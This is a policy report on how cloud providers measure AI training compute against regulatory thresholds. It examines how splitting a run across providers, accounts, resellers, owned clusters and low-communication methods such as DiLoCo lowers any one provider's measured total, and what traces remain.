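# How splitting AI training across clouds and owned hardware lowers measured compute

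## How providers measure compute and why one provider's total can be too low

Training compute is the total arithmetic that specialised chips perform to train an AI model, as they process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Regulators often use it because it roughly tracks how capable a model will be, and because people can count it before anyone uses the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a legal threshold for developers at 10^25 operations.

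Many developers rent some or all of their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A provider knows what it has rented out, to which account and for how long, so it is well placed to measure compute. But its records cover only its own data centres. When a customer does part of a training run elsewhere, the provider's total can be far below the compute used for the whole run, even if it measures its own share perfectly.

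### From chip-hours to FLOP

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, usually a multiplication or an addition. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in operations per second. A training run is all the computation that produces one model, and its size is its total number of FLOP. Cloud providers bill in chip-hours rather than FLOP. A chip-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour.

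Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers. The chip's peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation, the share of that peak which the chip actually achieves, is harder to pin down. Chips in training spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory, or for one calculation to finish so that another can start. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%. Their hardware-based formula multiplies the number of chips, the peak speed, the duration and the utilisation. The number of chips times the duration in hours is simply chip-hours, so:

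FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force, would take about 70 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s at 40% utilisation. That is roughly 29,000 chips working for 100 days. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 per hour.

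*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to the US Department of Commerce, estimates that reaching the same amount of compute in a shorter run of 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third as much, to train Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s.

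The accuracy of the conversion depends on the utilisation figure. The same 70 million chip-hours come to 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 60%, so the same invoice could imply a total below or above a 10^26 threshold. The total also depends on the number format, because chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally whatever its precision. At the same 40% utilisation, 70 million chip-hours of 8-bit training would come to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Where work in several formats shares a chip and can't be separated, they advise assuming the smallest format, which deliberately errs on the high side. An analyst who receives only a FLOP figure therefore needs the chip-hours, chip model, number format and utilisation behind it before comparing it with a threshold or another total.

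### The proposal to tie customer checks to total operations

Two months before their comment to the Commerce Department, Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone whose usage passes a set total of FLOP. KYC requires a provider to verify who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI. Egan and Heim tied the requirement to FLOP, which providers could calculate from their own bills using this conversion, without looking at a customer's code or data.

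In Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider keeps a running count of each customer's compute, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without having gone through the checks loses access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most developers would stay far below the threshold and a handful would go far above it. That expectation is about customers' total use, so it holds for each provider's count only if customers do all their work with one provider.

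### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of providers' records, based on their privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers, large and small. The table summarizes its findings.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | Value for measuring compute |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Links usage to a customer, though customers can falsify much of it |
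| Hardware ordered and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Gives chip-hours; very hard or impossible for the customer to alter |
| Network traffic and power consumption | Yes, for maintenance | Indicates which machines work together and how hard |
| Utilisation of chips and their memory | At some providers | Replaces an assumed utilisation with a measured one |
| Code, training data and training settings | No | Would show which model the work belongs to |

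A provider can use its billing records to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, which is the hardware's peak speed multiplied by the hours used and an assumed utilisation. Measurements from the machines give a more precise empirical budget. Neither method is quite routine, and no major provider publishes its exact procedure for allocating and metering usage. Power consumption rises when a chip is working, but not in proportion to the work. Chip utilisation is difficult to collect on "bare-metal" services, where the customer runs all the software on the machine. Chip-hours are the most reliable of these records. Heim and Egan point out that providers rarely put two customers on the same AI chip at once, so there is little doubt about which customer used the hours.

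Without the code, a cloud provider can estimate training compute only from the hardware and cannot use the other standard method, which starts from the model. Each parameter requires about two operations per token (a word or piece of a word) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out the correction. Total FLOP are therefore about six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this shortcut gives the 3.8 × 10^25 above, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that the model-based and hardware-based methods usually agree to within a factor of two. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept both, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer can calculate its training compute both ways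 and compare the results.

The provider also cannot normally tell from chip-hours alone what the customer used the chips for. The same chips might train one large model, train several small ones, or run a finished model for its users. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total as an upper bound on the compute of any single workload at that provider. Egan and Heim note that trial and refinement may bring a developer's total usage to two to four times the compute of the training run itself, so a customer billed for 10^26 FLOP could have used only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the run.

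Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of training compute. Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments and the computation used to generate reusable synthetic training data, but the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land describes them, include synthetic data generation. An invoice does not separate these uses from other computation.

A provider's figure tends to overstate the training done on its own premises, and it puts no upper limit on what the customer did elsewhere. Suppose a provider records 3 × 10^25 FLOP for one customer. The customer could have used 10^25 FLOP to train a model and the rest to serve users, or it could equally have done 30% of a 10^26 FLOP training run there.

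### One run, three clouds and an owned cluster

When US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting large sums across accounts or days, a practice known as structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines compute structuring, named after this practice, as splitting or modifying computing workloads to avoid regulation.

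Suppose the customer with the 10^26 run places 30% of it with one cloud, 25% with another and 20% with a third, and runs the remaining 25% on its own cluster. Chips and utilisation are the same everywhere.

| Where the work runs | Share of run | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 30% | 21 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| Cloud B | 25% | 17.5 million | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Cloud C | 20% | 14 million | 2 × 10^25 |
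| All three clouds | 75% | 52.5 million | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Customer's own cluster | 25% | 17.5 million | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Whole run | 100% | 70 million | 10^26 |

Every provider has counted correctly, but the largest total any of them recorded is less than a third of the run's compute. With the threshold at 10^26, no single cloud would reach even the 50% warning level that Egan and Heim suggested. If the three clouds pooled their records, their combined total would pass the 50% level but not the 80% level. The total reaches 10^26 only when the owned cluster is included.

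The missing operations are in other companies' records, so more careful measurement at any one cloud would not account for them. Even if Cloud A's chips had run at 100% of their peak speed, its 21 million chip-hours would come to only about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two kinds of error can offset each other in the pooled figure. An analyst who assumed 60% utilisation for the three clouds would get about 1.1 × 10^26 from their 52.5 million chip-hours and conclude that the run had crossed the threshold. That would be correct, but only because the inflated utilisation made up for a missing quarter of the work. With the correct utilisation of 40%, the same records give a total well below the threshold. When a joint total is this close to the threshold, an analyst needs measured utilisation and needs to know what else the customer was running.

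A single provider's total for a large developer may be incomplete even when no one intends to hide anything. Anthropic, for example, has had partnerships with both Amazon and Google. Dividing the work becomes structuring when the purpose is to avoid a rule, and a provider can't infer that purpose from chip-hours.

How much this problem matters in practice is debatable. Heim and colleagues consider a run spread over a single provider's data centres relatively straightforward to detect, because the provider has all the records. They think runs split across providers are harder to detect, but that the problem is limited. Each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times the compute of the last, they reason, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would have to split a next-generation run over more than ten providers to stay under it at each. Few companies can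 supply compute on that scale.

The reasoning is sound for runs far above a threshold but much weaker for a run close to one, like the run in the table. It also ignores the part that a customer runs on its own machines, and it relies on the technical difficulty of training across separate sites, which is shrinking. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that training methods which need less communication between sites increase the risk of compute structuring. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) likewise questions whether the most advanced training will keep needing large clusters that a regulator can detect.

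Providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and Heim and colleagues note that the amount and timing of this traffic can help show whether outside machines took part in a run. The traffic does not show how much computing those machines did. Cloud A lacks the figures for Clouds B and C, but those providers have them on their invoices, and a regulator with the right powers could request them. The owned cluster may have no invoices, because the customer is its own provider. Only the customer can count that cluster's 17.5 million chip-hours, and it has a reason to leave them out.

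## The ways a workload is divided and what each provider then sees

The customer with the 10^26 FLOP run used three clouds and its own cluster. Companies also divide work inside a single cloud, buy capacity through intermediaries and mix several kinds of chip. Each arrangement lowers a different measured total, so an analyst needs different records for each one to reconstruct the workload.

| Form of division | Total that falls | Who can still count the whole | Trace that remains |
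|---|---|---|---|
| Several accounts at one provider | Each account's | The provider | Shared owner, payment details or devices |
| Several regions of one provider | Each region's | The provider | One customer's invoices |
| Successive stages at different providers | Each provider's | The customer, or a regulator with every provider's records | A large file moving between providers; dates that follow on |
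| Simultaneous work at different providers | Each provider's | The customer, or a regulator with every provider's records | Repeated traffic between the sites |
| Purchase through a reseller or affiliate | The total under the customer's own name | The provider and the intermediary together | Resale contracts, ownership records |
| Rented and owned hardware | The rented total | The customer | Traffic with outside machines |
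| Chips that a rule does not list | The total that the rule covers | The provider, if it rents out all the chips | Invoices by chip model |

### Accounts and regions at one provider

Large organisations often hold several cloud accounts, such as one for each department. Suppose Cloud A compares each account separately with a reporting trigger, the amount at which a provider must report or examine a customer. If the 21 million chip-hours in the example were split equally across three accounts, each would show 7 million chip-hours, or 10^25 FLOP. Cloud A would see the full 3 × 10^25 FLOP only if it added the accounts together.

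The provider can easily add up the hours across the three accounts because it metered them all in the same way, knows which chips were used, and needs nobody's permission to read its own invoices. Establishing that the accounts belong to one customer is harder. Seferis and Fist point out that providers already record access times and device identifiers along with billing details, so accounts that share a payment card or the same devices are fairly easy to connect, even under false names. If the accounts share none of these details, the provider has to rely on KYC checks.

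A region is a group of data centres in one area, and a customer can usually rent chips in several regions from a single account. Project Rainier, the cluster that Anthropic uses at Amazon, has hundreds of thousands of chips across multiple US data centres, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*. A count by customer would capture Anthropic's use of the cluster, which a count by building would understate. Heim and colleagues accordingly focus on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centres, wherever the buildings are. They also warn that data centres spread around the world raise privacy and oversight problems. A provider may therefore know a customer's worldwide total even when a national regulator can obtain only the domestic part.

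Adding up accounts and regions restores only the provider's own total, which for Cloud A is still 30% of the run.

### One run at several providers

Each training step adjusts the parameters using one batch of data. The next step needs the adjusted parameters, some running averages that the software keeps, and the next batch of data. Developers regularly save the state of the run to a file, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose all their work if hardware fails.

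Sequential division uses the same file. The customer stops training at a checkpoint, copies it to another provider and continues from there. The remaining steps involve essentially the same arithmetic as they would have at the first provider, so the total FLOP hardly change. The customer must sign another contract, move the training data and set up the software again, which can take a lot of work if the new provider has a different family of chips. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economically feasible way to structure compute, because the technical details stay almost the same and only the logistics change.

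Each provider's records show an ordinary, smaller job. If the customer in the example used Clouds A, B and C in turn, the invoices would show work ending on one cloud as it began on the next, and a large file containing the model would move between them. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the parameters alone would take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

These traces can also have innocent explanations. A customer who downloads an openly published model to adapt it brings in the same sort of file, and a provider that can't read the customer's code has no direct way to tell the two cases apart. Developers may also have technical reasons to move between training stages. Kryś and colleagues note that post-training, the later stage that strengthens a model's abilities, is particularly well suited to scattered hardware because its methods can work with limited communication. A developer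 could do most of its training at one provider and the post-training at another without considering any threshold.

In parallel division, the providers' chips work at the same time. Each site typically holds a copy of the model, trains it on a different share of the data and regularly combines its changes with those of the other sites. Seferis and Fist describe the conventional version, in which the copies exchange roughly the model's own size in data after every batch. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that would be about 810 gigabytes per step, whereas sequential division needs one such transfer each time the run moves. Low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, often cuts the traffic by a factor of about 500. That would still average around 1.6 gigabytes per step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

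Parallel division tends to leave a stronger trace than sequential division. Kryś and colleagues think that the volume of data and the IP addresses at the other end of the connection might reveal parallel division, but that detection will be challenging unless providers share information. On its own, one provider can't see that the machines at the other end are AI chips that another provider has rented to the same customer.

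Seferis and Fist would treat traffic between sites as suspicious because, they argue, a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world. This reasonably describes a run in one cluster, but it is becoming a less dependable baseline. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, by combining several data centres. Traffic between sites is therefore good evidence that they worked together, but it does little to show why.

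Some projects have no single customer. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the hardware and no central body is in charge. Even if providers identified every contributor and added up every account, they would find nobody who owned the whole run. This was a small-scale problem in 2025. The decentralised models that Kryś and colleagues describe had around 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and no project had yet operated entirely without central coordination.

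A customer might also disguise training as another kind of computing, which could mislead a provider about what the chip-hours were used for but would not reduce their number.

### Resellers, affiliates and owned hardware

A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it to its own customers. The provider records the chip-hours under the reseller's name, and the reseller knows which customers used them. Suppose the customer in the example bought 14 million of its 21 million chip-hours directly from Cloud A and the other 7 million through a reseller of Cloud A's capacity. Cloud A would attribute 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the customer, a third less than the true total. Its figure for the reseller would combine those 7 million chip-hours with the usage of the reseller's other customers, so it could be far higher than what any one of them used.

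Asking the reseller to report as well solves the attribution problem but can lead to double counting. If Cloud A reports 21 million chip-hours, including the reseller's 7 million, and the reseller reports the same 7 million, an analyst who adds the reports gets 28 million. The analyst should replace Cloud A's figure for the reseller with the reseller's own figures, which is possible only if both reports identify the resold capacity.

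Affiliated companies cause a similar problem without any resale. If a parent and two subsidiaries each sign a contract in their own name, a provider that checks only those names will count three customers. KYC checks on ownership and control would connect them. The group's combined compute is then an upper limit on the compute used in any one of its training runs, just as a single company's total is, because the subsidiaries may not work on one another's models.

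In the largest contracts it can be hard to say who the provider is. At the data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, based on the company's share prospectus. Under the programme, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic presents this as a way of setting up its own data centres, although much of the arrangement is a lease.

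A rule that required "cloud providers" to report might cover Oracle at Abilene but not the partners in Anthropic Direct. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that an AI company should not be able to escape the requirements by classing its usage as internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. Their definition of a compute provider includes companies such as Meta that supply computing mainly to themselves, so the customer in the example would have to count its own cluster.

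The provider may also have a complete record of work that a rule leaves out. If a rule covers only chips on a list, or only those above a certain speed, hours on older chips don't count toward the regulated total, though they still appear on the invoice. If Cloud A's customer had done a third of its work there on unlisted chips, the regulated figure would fall from 3 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the chips had performed just as many operations. Total chip-hours would probably rise, because older chips need more hours for the same work, so hours on different chip models need to be weighted before they are added.

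A list may omit a chip because of who designed it, as well as because of its age. Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and Google designs TPUs. A list based on NVIDIA's products could leave out the chips used in some of the largest training clusters.

### Why leading developers use several providers

Anthropic (2026) said in April that it trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA chips because it can then match each workload to the chips best suited to it, and because the variety gives customers better performance and greater resilience. In another announcement that month, Anthropic said it uses more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and acknowledged that growing demand had strained its infrastructure and made the service less reliable at peak hours.

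The prospectus, as Forlini describes it, discusses cost and dependence more openly than those announcements to customers and the press, which emphasise resilience. Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its workloads among different chips, now including AMD's, at different clouds. The software helps to keep costs down and reduces reliance on any one supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also compete with it, and the prospectus warns that they could put their own computing needs first or learn from Anthropic's usage how much compute it requires. A developer can therefore have a purely commercial reason for not wanting any one supplier to know its total compute.

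Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of how its spending is divided. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google (about 44% of the three-cloud total), $110.0 billion with Amazon (40%) and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (16%). Forlini adds deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, for NVIDIA chips that SpaceX owns. A regulator who asked only the three clouds for their records would miss SpaceX, potentially as large a supplier as Google.

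Dollar commitments are only a rough guide to training compute, however. Anthropic owes the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, and it describes Amazon as its primary training partner even though its commitment to Google is larger. Part of the money also pays for work other than training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on research and development, with less than a third estimated to have gone on serving customers. That split covers the whole company, and the split at Amazon could be quite different.

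OpenAI's list of suppliers grew over the same period. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (July 2025) reported that Google had joined Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. A later $38 billion agreement with Amazon gave OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips, and OpenAI cited unprecedented demand for computing power. When OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras for capacity to run finished models, it described its strategy as a resilient portfolio "that matches the right systems to the right workloads".

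Training is less varied than the list of contracts suggests. IT Brief UK names five clouds and four chip suppliers, but reports that OpenAI's training fleet still runs on NVIDIA chips. OpenAI says it trains its most advanced models on supercomputers including Oracle's at Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater machines. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* names only Abilene as the training site for GPT-5.5.

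A company that trains at several providers may not have split any single run between them. Public statements show that Anthropic and OpenAI train models on more than one company's hardware, but not that either has trained one model at two providers at the same time. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centres, but those data centres may have belonged to a single provider. An analyst who adds up OpenAI's invoices from Oracle and Microsoft gets a sound total for OpenAI, but that total may well combine different models.

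Electricity is a major reason for using several sites. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, enough for some 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. Stargate, the $500 billion building programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, has seven US locations, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Finance also affects who owns the data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own but could not borrow on competitive terms, so it turned to renting. Some models are trained in one place, and Kryś and colleagues give xAI's Grok 3 as an example.

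Law-abiding developers divide their work among providers because of chip scarcity, power, price and resilience, so the fact that a customer uses four providers reveals almost nothing about its intentions. It may be avoiding a reporting threshold, or it may need more chips than any single supplier can deliver. An analyst has grounds for suspicion only if the customer does something these reasons don't explain, such as repeatedly stopping just short of the threshold at a provider with spare capacity.

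Neither Seferis and Fist nor Kryś and colleagues describe a documented case of a developer dividing work to avoid a compute threshold. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it. The absence of such a case is weak reassurance, because providers do not routinely combine their records and a successful attempt might never be discovered.

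Splitting a workload makes little difference to whether the very largest developers are found to cross today's thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in just under three days and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. Oracle's records alone could therefore show OpenAI passing either threshold, whatever it did elsewhere. If a developer's entire run is only slightly above a threshold, leaving out one provider's records can make the run appear to fall below it.

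## What it costs to train across separate sites

Dividing a run among providers makes training less efficient, because sites that train one model at the same time have to keep their copies of it in agreement. If the links between them are slow, either the chips spend much of their time waiting or the sites communicate less and may end up with a worse model. This loss of efficiency has been shrinking, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that many proposals for monitoring AI rely on it staying large.

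### Sharing updates at every step

The simplest way to divide training among sites in parallel is data-parallel training, in which every site starts with an identical copy of the model. Each site runs its share of a batch through its copy and calculates a gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's errors on that data. The sites exchange their gradients, average them, and all apply the same average, so the copies are identical again when the next batch begins.

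A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so at 2 bytes per number, each exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. The next step can't start until the exchange finishes, so if the chips take 10 seconds to process a batch, the speed of the link determines how much of their time they spend working.

| Link speed | Time for one 200 GB exchange | Share of time the chips compute |
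|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 4.4 hours | 0.06% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 27 minutes | 0.6% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 6% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 16 seconds | 38% |
| 3,200 gigabits per second | 0.5 seconds | 95% |

On the 10-gigabit link, a run of 100,000 steps would include about 185 days of waiting. The table slightly understates the wait when many sites take part. They commonly pass their gradients round in a ring, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this sends about twice the gradient's size over each site's link. Inside a data centre, the wait mostly disappears because chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, machines exchange tens, and the software sends finished parts of the gradient while the chips are still calculating the rest.

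A company that can afford its own fibre can train across distant sites with little slowdown. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, models a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, split among 23 sites in the eastern United States that together draw 10 gigawatts. The sites share full gradients at every step over 4,800 kilometres of fibre. At that scale, a developer would use batches so large that each would take about 5 seconds to process, so an exchange lasting a quarter of a second would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run.

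Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, so the links between sites would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. About $290 million would go on laying fibre and the rest on switches.

Epoch AI's network is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes coordination within each site. NVIDIA has tried something similar on a smaller scale, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. AIgazine, citing NVIDIA's developer blog, reports that training ran at more than 96% of single-site speed.

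An overhead of a few per cent would not deter a developer with its own network. But such a network requires permits, construction and one company in charge, so a regulator has a fair chance of finding out about it. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because long links between sites add points of failure and make the engineering harder.

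### Sharing less often

A customer who rents from three clouds is unlikely to have terabit links between them, but low-communication training removes most of the need for such links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only the net change. If the sites in the example exchanged updates over the 10-gigabit link every 500 steps, the chips would wait for 160 seconds in every 5,160 and compute 97% of the time instead of 6%.

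The difficulty is that the copies drift apart. Each one learns from different data, and averaging copies that have drifted does not give the model that a single site would have produced. Google DeepMind researchers led by Arthur Douillard published a method for dealing with this, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences:

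average change = mean over all sites of (shared parameters at the start − site's parameters after its own steps)

DiLoCo treats this change as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, the software that decides how far to move the shared parameters. The second optimiser keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which gave much better models than simple averaging, where the change is just subtracted from the parameters. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss of performance.

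Developers can also make each message smaller by storing every number in fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Both methods degrade the information the sites share, although saving the unsent part recovers some of it.

Model quality falls as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI bases its estimate on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves at different sizes. Going from one copy to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as many FLOP to train an equally good model. Epoch AI extrapolates the trend, admittedly naively, to about 6 times as many FLOP for 10,000 copies.

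On the same trend, four copies would need about 1.3 times as many FLOP as a single-site run. The customer in the running example, who uses three clouds and an owned cluster, would need 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to match a single-site run of 10^26. Cloud A's 30% share would be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25. Dividing a run in parallel over slow links therefore raises the total compute, though each provider still sees less than if it hosted the whole run.

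DiLoCo also leaves the link idle most of the time and then needs all its capacity at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to spread the traffic out by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. Epoch AI reports that this method, with each number cut to 4 bits, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data-parallel training.

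Later work suggests that parts of the method are fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of the overlap without the division into fragments, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings that Streaming DiLoCo's developers recommend. The overlap also saved almost no time on slow links, because an exchange can run alongside only about five steps of computing. The test doesn't refute the full method, but it means that savings reported for separate techniques can't simply be multiplied together.

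Adding copies still caused a loss as of November 2026. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting it, in which each site contacts more of the others as the number of copies grows but sends each of them only a small part of the model.

### How large the demonstrations are

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, was an early test of DiLoCo on ordinary internet connections. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as the first globally trained model at the 10-billion-parameter scale. The model was trained on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

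The model was weak, but the training method may not be the reason. Epoch AI rates it about level with a conventionally trained model that used similar compute and came out around the same time.

Covenant-72B is much larger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in return for rewards on a blockchain. At least 70 participants joined at some point, with no more than 20 contributing to any one update. Each trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent an update compressed to less than 1/146 of its full size. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. (Lidin and colleagues call this "compute utilization", but it is a share of time and not the share of peak speed that an analyst needs to convert chip-hours into FLOP.)

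The stated link speeds look too low. At the stated compression settings, each participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 such updates at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The connections were probably several times faster than that, though still far slower than a data centre's.

On tests of knowledge and reasoning, Covenant-72B came close to two conventionally trained models of similar size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting the training across sites, because the models trained on different data and Llama 2 had nearly twice as much. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 was a modest achievement by the standards of the leading developers.

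At six operations per parameter per training token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is about 1/21 of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and less than 1/200 of 10^26. Lidin and colleagues' settings imply that the full network performed about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would have needed about four years to reach the EU threshold and about forty to reach 10^26.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, gives better evidence on quality because it compares divided and undivided runs of the same model. In this version of DiLoCo, sites no longer wait for one another. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments of the model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

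With eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, the team found no consistent drop in performance compared with conventional training. One 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on text tests when its training was divided and 70.1% when it was not. The team also reports that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, so the 1.5-fold penalty from the earlier study may be too high for large runs. Nobody has published a controlled comparison near 10^25 FLOP.

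*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation of eight data centres, the paper's method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

Very large developers might save money by dividing a run this way. In a conventional run, one failed chip can stop all the others. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, and found that conventional training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue on fewer chips. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised the figure to 88%. If real clusters behave similarly, reliability will be another reason for developers to divide their training.

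DiLoCo and similar methods need a full copy of the model at every site, which excludes small participants. Two other projects in 2026 split the model's layers across machines, which passed intermediate results along a chain. In one, Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Their 330 machines were mostly consumer computers, and owners connected or disconnected them more than 1,200 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

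Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos began training at five US data centres, using chips from several providers. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of a single data centre.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
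| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 0.007% |

Orion-100B had the most parameters but used by far the least compute, because Macrocosmos stopped training after two days to save money. Analysts therefore need the number of tokens processed, as well as the parameter count, to estimate a run's compute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for a much larger model on the network behind Covenant-72B, and that run's compute would also depend on its token count. No compute total published for a later run over the internet exceeds Covenant-72B's.

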